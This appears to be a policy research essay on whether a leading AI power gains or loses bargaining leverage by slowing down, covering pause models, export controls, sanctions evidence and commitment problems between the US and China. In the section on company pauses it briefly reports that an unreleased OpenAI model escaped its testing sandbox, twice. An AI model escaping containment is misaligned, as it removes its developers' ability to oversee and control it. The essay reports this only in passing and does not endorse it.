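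The halted leader keeps some lead for a year but loses most of it early. By the same formula, 59% of the gap is left after three months, 31% after six and 12% after nine. A three-month halt therefore takes up a quarter of the catch-up time but closes about two-fifths of the capability gap. If leverage depends on the gap, even a short halt weakens the leader's hand more than one would expect from the 12-month figure.

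Proposition 2 covers a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader moves at a constant speed *v*, the gap drifts towards (*v* − *a*) ÷ *δ*. The leader never loses first place if *v* is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. If *v* is lower, the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. With the numbers above, the threshold is about a fifth of the leader's former speed. At half its former speed, the leader can keep about 37% of its original gap indefinitely.

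In this model, slowing the leader also slows the follower, because there is less to copy. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower eventually slows to half speed too, without having agreed to anything. This is a reason to go first that the bargaining example leaves out. It would be a weaker reason in practice if Chinese developers rely on their own research more than Gan assumes.

In Gan's full model, computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. Diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. At full speed, the leader devotes half its computing power to making AI more capable, but it would need to devote only about 0.86% to stay in first place permanently. If the leader used 0.5% for this and a quarter for safety research, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

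These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the share that comes from diffusion. If the catch-up still took 12 months, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

Gan's model also estimates how much a leader can reduce the risk alone. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and keeps up its safety research, the chance falls to 29%, compared with 27% if both pause. On these numbers, a leader would get nearly all the benefit of a year's joint pause without an agreement, but it would use up its whole lead, and a longer pause would need the follower to join.

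The 29% assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That is optimistic, because the other country's AI could still cause a catastrophe afterwards. Even if both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of a catastrophe is 79% if the danger lasts until both reach that level, compared with 7% if it ends when the first does.

How a leader slows down also matters. Suppose it slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling, while the follower races. This makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up. If the leader instead spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the chance falls to 41%.

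### A slowdown the leader can reverse

In a conditional slowdown, the leader offers or continues restraint only if the follower reciprocates. For example, it can promise to slow down as soon as the follower does. Until then, its lead and the no-deal payoffs of 40 and 20 stay the same. However, the follower gets no evidence that the leader will keep its promise, and may wait for the leader to slow down first.

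The leader could also slow down first for a trial period and resume if the follower doesn't slow down too. Suppose a three-month halt leaves 59% of the gap, and the no-deal payoffs move from 40 for the leader and 20 for the follower towards 30 each in proportion as the gap closes. The no-deal payoffs would then be about 36 and 24, and a deal would give the leader 56. If the leader then resumes its old speed, Proposition 2 implies that the gap grows back towards its original size, because the follower can no longer gain ground by copying alone. Half of the lost gap returns in about five months. A trial therefore weakens the leader's bargaining position much less than a slowdown that lasts until the follower catches up, provided neither side reaches a decisive capability in the meantime.

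In Gan's full model, the leader can recover even from a very long pause. If it pauses for 36 months while the follower races, the follower passes it. But the leader keeps adding computing power during the pause, and it still finishes first, less than four months after restarting. Gan warns that a temporary lead might be valuable in itself, since the state that holds it could use it before either side finishes.

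The follower also has to believe that the leader would resume. A company can reverse its decision overnight, but a government that has written a speed limit into law would have to repeal it, and researchers who have moved to safety work may not want to move back. The leader, in turn, has to be able to tell whether the follower has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint breaks down when rivals can hide their progress for too long, and Gan treats secret advances during an agreed pause as a separate monitoring problem.

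### Sharing discoveries instead of slowing down

A leader could also give up some of its advantage without slowing down. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the research organisation GovAI, analyses a bargain in which the leader shares discoveries and the follower stops racing in return. In each round of the model, either state may pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Neither state knows how far away transformative AI is.

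Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something new, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts doing research, the race resumes permanently.

When winning is valuable and ordinary AI is useful enough to make racing worthwhile even from far behind, the bargain holds only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a follower that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a gap of two, both sides keep the bargain. With a gap of three or more, the leader stops sharing because it would probably win a race anyway.

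Giving up part of a lead can destroy a deal or make one possible. A leader that lets its gap shrink from two to one loses the follower's cooperation, but letting it shrink from three to two makes the leader's promise to share believable. The leader may still not gain from going from three to two, since racing with a gap of three could be worth more to it than a bargain with a gap of two.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race is sometimes less reliable than sharing. The follower falls further behind with each discovery the leader makes, until the leader can stop paying without fearing a new race. A follower that foresees this will start racing earlier, and the leader, expecting that, will not pay in the first place. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. Sharing keeps the follower close enough to punish a leader that cheats.

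Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and got help with civilian nuclear energy. They also found versions of the bargain that work when one side cannot see whether the other is cheating. But for AI, the bargain needs a technology that is useful to share and doesn't bring the follower much closer to the dangerous kind. General-purpose models may be hard to divide this way. American chip controls and Amodei's proposals against distillation aim to withhold technology rather than share it.

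### When a company pauses and the country does not

The restraint in 2026 came from companies. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a Verge report, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September, after another escape.

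On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research runs continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

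A delay like this can hurt a company much more than it hurts the country. Suppose one American company is three months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it pauses for six weeks, it loses half its lead at home, and the American lead over China falls to seven and a half months. If it pauses for more than three months, the domestic rival overtakes it and the American lead stops shrinking at six months. One company's pause can therefore shorten the American lead by no more than that company's lead over the next American developer, as long as the others keep going.

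If all the American companies slow down together, none of them loses its place at home, but no domestic rival keeps advancing to maintain the national lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. Slowing down together protects commercial advantage, but preserving the American lead also requires slowing China down, through either an agreement or the chip controls he supports. The critics' argument about leverage therefore applies fully to his second step, and much less to what Anthropic and OpenAI have done on their own.

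Not all American rivals followed. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared August to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reported that Meta did not slow down, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. OpenAI's leaders responded to Anthropic's November announcement within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

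Anthropic's earlier promise to let in outside evaluators spread further. Amodei pointed out that the White House accord with AI companies recommends similar steps for the whole industry. He thinks a company's example has more influence when the company is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training, so the spread of that promise is weak evidence that other companies would copy a slowdown.

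It is hard to tell how much the pauses hurt the companies that paused. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal forecast. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2, not the pause, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The pause may have contributed to the model's weaknesses, but nobody has shown that it did.

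China's government did not reciprocate. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Singer suspected that the response reflected the state of relations with the United States and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. He left open whether China would gain ground in the meantime. In early December the Chinese developer MiniMax released a model to strong reviews, within days of Anthropic's announcement and too soon to be a response to it. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* described Chinese competition as rising.

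These events are a poor test of whether a leader loses leverage by going first. Trump rejected a slowdown while some of the companies were slowing down, and his government tightened the chip rules in November. China never faced an American government that had restrained itself, so we can't tell from its reaction whether it would have asked for more.

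## Does pressure on the follower make it readier to sign?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters of these export controls usually defend them as a way to preserve the American lead and deny the technology to China's military, but some also argue that the controls make an agreement more likely. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and China cannot yet make enough good chips. If the controls hold, China should expect to lose the race, which gives it more reason to want a deal.

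### The case for pressure

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, argued that China would be readier to sign if it were further behind. McGuire put China eight months behind and thought that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, since China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. He argued that as long as China thinks it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that stops it from doing so. Once it sees that the gap is wide and growing, and fears what American models can do, it will value even a modest limit on American AI. He thought China would also be more likely to keep the agreement, because it would expect the United States to detect cheating with its superior models.

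McGuire supports his view with the 2024 AI talks between the United States and China. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that China treats safety talks as a way to get technology, and that any dialogue should exclude export controls. But the complaints also suggest that China might give something up to have the controls lifted.

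Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could lock in a 12-to-24-month lead by closing the gaps in its controls. The gaps include chip smuggling, foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese developers, and distillation. Anthropic expects such a lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the controls even if they never led to a deal.

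The larger estimates of the possible lead may be optimistic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. Chip controls alone would not fully prevent China from following, since Chinese researchers also learn from published work and from using American models.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling, or holding back China's AI development, to get a mutual deal, an exchange their subtitle describes as "Trade Throttling for Pacing". Other supporters of controls compare the controls to weapons, which a state gives up as part of a treaty, not before talks begin.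 They argue that if the United States gave China equal access to chips first, China would be well placed to race and would have little reason to stop.

### What pressure does to the terms

In the base example, the leader expects 40 points without a deal and the follower 20, and they split a deal 60 to 40. Suppose export controls take 10 points from the follower's no-deal payoff and 5 from the leader's, because the leader's chipmakers lose sales. The no-deal payoffes become 35 and 10, the surplus grows from 40 to 55, and an even split of it gives the leader 62.5 and the follower 37.5. Each side now gains 27.5 points by signing, up from 20, so the follower has more reason to sign even though it gets worse terms.

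However, the follower can retaliate, for example by withholding materials the leader needs. If this lowers the leader's no-deal payoff to 25, the split becomes 57.5 to 42.5, and the leader is worse off than if it had applied no pressure. The controls lower the follower's no-deal payoff by 10 points, so the leader gets better terms only if its own no-deal payoff falls by less than that, counting losses from retaliation.

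McGuire and Anthropic expect controls to widen the lead, which could raise the leader's no-deal payoff. Suppose controls raise that payoff from 40 to 50 and lower the follower's from 20 to 10. The leader's share of a deal rises from 60 to 70, but the surplus is still 40, and the follower still gains only 20 by signing. This kind of pressure improves the leader's terms without making a deal more attractive to the follower. If the leader gave up the better terms and kept offering the old split of 60 and 40, the follower would gain 30 by signing.

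| | No-deal payoffs (leader, follower) | Split of a deal | Each side's gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 40, 20 | 60, 40 | 20 |
| Controls that cost both sides | 35, 10 | 62.5, 37.5 | 27.5 |
| The same controls, with retaliation | 25, 10 | 57.5, 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Controls that widen the lead | 50, 10 | 70, 30 | 20 |

Pressure also lowers the leader's payoff if the talks fail. If the chance of a deal without pressure is 30%, the leader can expect 46 points on average. With controls that hurt both sides, the chance has to be at least 40% for the leader to do as well, or almost 65% if the follower retaliates.

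McGuire's argument is partly about what China believes. In the earlier example of two overconfident governments, the leader expected 65 points without a deal and the follower expected 40, so no division of 100 points could satisfy both. Controls that lowered the follower's expectation to 30 would make a deal possible, as long as they raised the leader's by less than 5. A government that tightens controls to get its rival to negotiate can therefore fail if it becomes too confident to negotiate itself.

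### Whether a deal would end the pressure

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. For a compellent threat to work, the target has to believe that the pressure will continue if it refuses and end if it complies. If it expects the same treatment either way, it has no reason to give anything up.

The split of 62.5 and 37.5 depends on the controls ending when the follower signs. Suppose instead that they stay in place and continue to reduce the follower's payoff by 10 points and the leader's by 5. The deal is then worth 85 points, not 100. With no-deal payoffs of 35 and 10, the surplus is 40 and the split is 55 to 30. In this example, permanent controls win no concession from the follower. It gains 20 by signing, the same as without any controls, and both sides end up with less.

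But controls may hurt the follower more during a race than during a pause. If permanent controls lower its payoff by 10 points while both sides race and by only 4 while both hold back, a deal still reduces that loss by 6 points. McGuire's plan depends on an effect like this, because he would keep the controls and offer limits on American AI in return for limits on Chinese AI.

Anthropic and Amodei also want to keep the controls. Neither names a Chinese concession that would end them, and Anthropic describes maintaining the lead as a prerequisite for getting good terms. For China, the controls are therefore closer to a permanent condition than to a threat it can avoid by complying. Goldstein and Salib's exchange fits Schelling's conditions better, but the United States would have to give up controls that many of its officials want for military reasons and accept that China could then catch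 up more easily.

The two governments also disagree about who should move first. In a syndicated report that NDTV republished, Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that China would like the United States to remove export controls and company blacklists if it wants to cooperate on AI, and that dialogue first requires mutual trust. Americans who support a trade would lift controls only as part of a deal. The two sides could resolve this by exchanging concessions in stages, with the United States easing a control each time China accepted and kept a limit.

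Some forms of relief are easier to take back than others. The United States cannot recover chips once China has them, but an American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer at any time. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, considers a scenario in which Trump lets Chinese developers rent computing power from the large American cloud companies. The United States could then cut off access if China cheated, but it could also do so while China was complying, so China might not count rented computing power as much of a concession.

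The United States has won concessions from other countries by offering access to chips. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, describes a "strategy of leverage", in which Washington supplies chips to countries that accept its conditions, such as security rules for AI or distance from China. Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, followed this pattern. G42 reportedly met specific demands, selling its stakes in Chinese firms and removing Huawei equipment, and the United States approved the partnership in return. But the Emirates are an American partner with no prospect of overtaking the United States, so the case is weak evidence of what China would concede.

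### What research on sanctions found

Export controls are a form of economic sanction. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues examined 204 sanctions episodes and judged 34% at least partly successful. The rate was 51% when the sanctioning country wanted a modest change of policy, and about 30% when it wanted a major change or tried to weaken the target's military. If export controls follow the same pattern, pressure would work better for an agreement on incident notification than for limits on training, although limits on training are the main reason for wanting leverage.

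Even 34% may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He found that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never conceded.

These figures may also understate the effect of pressure. A target that fears sanctions may give in when threatened, which leaves mostly stubborn targets to be sanctioned. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Drezner found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, with larger concessions than in disputes where sanctions were imposed. For AI, this favours holding some measures in reserve. The United States has already imposed its main chip controls, so it can now threaten only the measures it has not yet used. If it closes every loophole at once, as Anthropic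 recommends, it will have few threats left and will need to offer relief from the controls.

Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is less encouraging for supporters of pressure on China. He argued that states are most willing to impose sanctions on adversaries but get smaller concessions from them than from allies. A target that expects more conflict worries that anything it gives up now will weaken it in the next dispute. In the base example with controls, the follower gains 27.5 points by signing. If it expects to lose 30 points in later disputes because of its concessions, it will refuse that split, while an ally that expects to lose only 5 would accept.

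McGuire's own evidence suggests that China has such expectations. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He takes this as a reason to apply more pressure, but on Drezner's account it is also a reason to expect less from that pressure.

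### China's counter-pressure

China has put pressure on the United States too. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China imposed controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during the tariff war, and broadened them in October.

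Shortly before the October measures, the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they held at least a 50 percent stake. Liu (2025) reported in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* that the change could affect tens of thousands of companies and that China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response.

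Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce in South Korea. China suspended many of its mineral controls for a year, and the United States reduced tariffs. It also suspended its rule on subsidiaries until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025), a law firm's summary. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* concluded that Chinese retaliation had made Trump back down.

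The truce resembles the third row of the table, in which retaliation leaves both sides with more to gain from a deal. But this deal removed some of the measures the two governments had recently imposed on each other, and it contained no limits on AI. China still has considerable leverage. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The American AI boom also depends on China for many data centre components, according to Chan's syndicated report, republished by NDTV.

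The United States also tried relaxing its controls. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's most advanced. *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a Tech Trenches newsletter citing Reuters, reported that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no chips had shipped. The Chinese government told firms to pause their orders and steered them towards domestic chips. NDTV reported in September that China was still avoiding the H200 to develop its own industry.

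This was a poor test of trading export controls for restraint, because the United States attached a 25% tariff to the sales and asked for no limits on AI in return. It does suggest that China values permission to buy American chips less than supporters of such a trade might hope. China may also doubt that the permission would last, and a Chinese industry that relied on the H200 would be more exposed to the next American threat.

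China still wants the computing power. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia on chips that the United States will not sell to China. The American rule of November 2026 targets this practice. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than roughly 760 H200s provide. The rule also requires licences for certain chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

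China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. But China has mostly held back so far. At the Shenzhen summit it pledged more cooperation on AI, and on 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so.

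Supporters of pressure can fairly cite this as evidence that tighter controls need not end talks. It is weaker evidence that controls produce concessions, since China has accepted no limit on its AI development. China can also still threaten to restrict exports, because its suspension of the minerals ban lasts only until 27 January 2027 and a separate pause on additional rare-earth controls ends on 10 January.

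A common argument for keeping the existing controls is that the diplomatic damage is already done, so easing them would lose leverage without restoring trust. This argument seems weaker as a case for adding new controls, because China's minerals ban followed an expansion of the chip controls and its broader rare-earth restrictions followed the rule on subsidiaries.

### Whether leverage wears out

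Winter-Levy reported that supporters of the leverage strategy wanted to use American chips as a bargaining tool before Chinese production grew. Rhodium Group has estimated how quickly that could happen by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

| American controls | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
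|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with regulated remote access | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict and well enforced | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls would more than triple the American advantage in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but raise it by only two-thirds if it grows quickly. Fast growth would give the leader a reason to settle early, while the follower could expect better terms by stalling. But the advantage in 2030 matters less if AI becomes decisive sooner. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, when the American advantage under strict controls would probably still be large. Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two policies most likely.

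Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls speed up China's own chip industry, while sales would keep China dependent on American technology. If he is right, each use of the controls makes the next less effective. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, replied that the idea of keeping China "hooked" ignores its drive for self-reliance. Anthropic points out that China launched its major chip programmes years before the controls. China's decision to turn down Nvidia's H200 chip supports CNAS and Anthropic. But it came after three years of controls, which may have convinced China that relying on American suppliers was dangerous. China's leverage over minerals could weaken in the same way, since American officials are urging other countries to find alternative suppliers.

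Frequent changes of policy can also make threats less believable. The United States restricted sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and offered the stronger H200 eight months later. In November 2026 it tightened the rules on remote access, and in the same week Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips, a newer generation, in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The Commerce Department's announcement attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of divisions within the government. China has reason to doubt that American threats or promises of relief will last.

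Congress could make the threat more believable. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have signalled that they will push for stricter chip controls, and GZERO Media expects lawmakers to add some to the annual defence bill. But if Congress writes the controls into law, the president may lose the power to lift them in return for a Chinese concession. A law could preserve that power by specifying which limits China would have to accept and which controls would end once the United States had verified China's compliance.

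## Why might a large lead make the leader's promises harder to believe?

A leader that is pulling away will soon be strong enough to demand new terms, whatever it has signed. A follower that foresees this may refuse the deal, or try to stop the leader while it still can. McGuire and other supporters of pressure, by contrast, expect China to become more willing to sign as it falls further behind.

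### A rising state's promises

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting harms both of them. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which arises because no world government can enforce the division.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide something valuable in each period, and one, here the leader, is about to become stronger. The follower can fight now or accept the leader's offer and wait. Once the leader is stronger, it will concede only what the follower could then get by fighting. It can promise more beforehand, but nothing would make it keep the promise. In a dispute over AI, fighting could mean any forceful step that settles the matter, from sabotaging data centres to open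 war.

Suppose the two sides divide one unit in each period and the discount factor is 0.9, so receiving one unit in every period from now on is worth 10. If the follower acts now, it can expect 0.4 of the unit in each period, worth 4 in total. Acting also brings a one-time loss of 1, so its net value is 3.

If the follower waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole unit. From the next period on, fighting would win it only a smaller share, *q*, worth 10*q* − 1 after the cost, and the leader concedes exactly that much. Waiting is therefore worth at most

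1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 1).

This reaches 3 only if *q* is at least about 0.32.

| Share the follower could win later (*q*) | What the leader then concedes, in total | Most that waiting is worth now | Does the deal survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.0 | 3.70 | Yes |
| 0.35 | 2.5 | 3.25 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.80 | No |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.90 | No |

A drop of about a fifth in the follower's prospects, from 0.4 to 0.32, is enough to make the deal collapse. Yet both sides would prefer a lasting agreement to fighting. If the leader also loses 1 by fighting, a fight gives it 5 and the follower 3, while a permanent split of 0.6 and 0.4 would give them 6 and 4. The leader could sign that agreement in good faith and still revise it one period later.

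In Nash's model, every fall in the follower's no-deal payoff improves the leader's terms, because both sides keep any deal they sign. Here, the leader gets 7 as long as the deal holds, since it only has to give the follower the 3 that the follower could get by acting. If *q* drops below 0.32, they fight and the leader gets 5. So the lead that gives the leader leverage can also destroy the deal. A leader that expects to push *q* down to 0.2 would be better off limiting its own growth to keep *q* at 0.33. Fearon notes that rising states have sometimes done something similar. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack.

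### The size and speed of the shift

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind coups, civil wars and wars between states. A deal fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus. He measures the shift as what the rising side could secure by fighting next period, discounted to today, minus what it could secure by fighting now.

In the example, peace is worth 10 in total, and fighting is worth 5 to the leader and 3 to the follower, so peace yields a surplus of 2. If *q* falls to 0.2, the leader could secure 7 by fighting next period, which is worth 6.3 today. That is 1.3 more than it could secure by fighting now, but still less than the surplus, so a deal is possible. If *q* falls to 0.1, the gain from waiting is 2.2, which exceeds the surplus, and no deal can hold.

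Powell's threshold for *q* is therefore about 0.12, much lower than the 0.32 in Fearon's model. The thresholds differ because Fearon lets the stronger leader dictate later terms, while Powell calculates the most that the leader could credibly concede, which is everything above what it could get by fighting. If the two sides split the later surplus evenly, the threshold is about 0.22. A deal can therefore survive a larger lead if the follower expects to keep some say in later negotiations.

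The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose *q* still falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but in three steps, through 0.33 and 0.265. Then even a leader that dictates terms can keep the peace. It has to give the follower 93% of the unit in the first period, about 82% in the second and 75% in the third, then only 10% after that. A slow decline lets the leader spread compensation over several periods instead of relying on a single transfer that may be too small. If AI systems that improve their successors could turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one within months, that shift would be harder to manage than the rise of a state, which usually takes decades.

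### Why good intentions and better information may not help

In Fearon's model, the follower acts because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects the leader to attack it later. This can happen even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and agree on who is stronger. Exchanging test methods or incident reports could therefore reduce misunderstandings between the United States and China without solving this problem.

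Fearon illustrates this with the First World War. German leaders expected Russia to keep growing stronger. Russia could have promised not to push its interests in the Balkans so far that it endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But once Russia was stronger, it would have gained by breaking the promise, so the promise would not have been worth making. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doubts it caused the war by itself.

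Concessions can create the same problem when they themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A follower that agrees to stop training advanced models also gives up some of the strength it would need to resist later demands. But Fearon found that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession shifts power a great deal. Computing power and training time can be limited in small steps, which makes them easier to bargain over than a strategic island.

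Powell adds that an indivisible prize is not in itself a reason to fight, because two states could draw lots for it. In the earlier race where the leader had an 80% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe was 50%, racing was worth 41 points to the leader and 14 to the follower. Drawing lots at the same odds would double these values to 82 and 28, if the winner could then develop AI safely. But the loser of the draw would have a strong reason to start racing again, so even if "whoever wins AI wins" is correct, the obstacle to a deal is still commitment.

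### What could make a promise of restraint believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed likely to get far more powerful AI before they did. The rivals' most extreme fear is that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way on everything indefinitely, and use it to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest call this "trampling".

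Two problems make it difficult for the leading state to reassure other countries. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to the leading state after AI has transformed its economy and military, and other countries may no longer be able to impose it. The type-shift problem is that the state's intentions can change. A different government may be in office when the advantage arrives, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

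Rivals may also judge the American government by what its companies say. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power.

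A leader can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the leader bears the loss.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
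| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad to show support for an ally | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running that base | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds and can refuse to return | Yes, if the cost is large enough |

Their formal appendix explains the last column. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader chooses a signal, and the follower then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, in which each side would lose *c*. If there is no conflict, the leader gets a decisive advantage and can use it. An aggressive leader gains *V*<sub>D</sub> by using it, while a restrained leader gains nothing. If the leader uses it, the follower loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*.

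Suppose *c* is 20 and both *V*<sub>D</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> are 100. An aggressive leader would accept a cost of up to 120 to send a signal that prevents a conflict, because it would avoid a loss of 20 and then gain 100. A restrained leader would accept a cost of no more than 20. Any sunk or instalment cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader from signalling would also deter the restrained one, so bearing such a cost can't show that a leader is restrained.

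Tied hands and reducible costs can make both kinds of leader hold back, but only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 100 in the example. They reveal which kind the follower faces only in the special case where an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused and the cost is at least 120.

The appendix also considers a restrained leader that may later turn aggressive, with probability *p*. The follower will then hold back only if *p* is at most *c* ÷ *V*<sub>B</sub>, or 20% in the example. Patell and Guest apply this limit to tied hands, but in their model a penalty of at least 100 would also restrain a leader that had turned aggressive. Changing intentions are therefore dangerous mainly when the penalty is too small, or when a later government values domination more than anyone expected.

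In practice, a large enough penalty is hard to arrange. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but the Trump administration said it needed no congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

Patell and Guest's most concrete idea for a reducible cost is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This deals with a flaw in simpler schemes, where the leader could wait until it had its deposit back and then attack. However, the United States would be seriously vulnerable, and a state with a decisive advantage might be able to take the chips by force.

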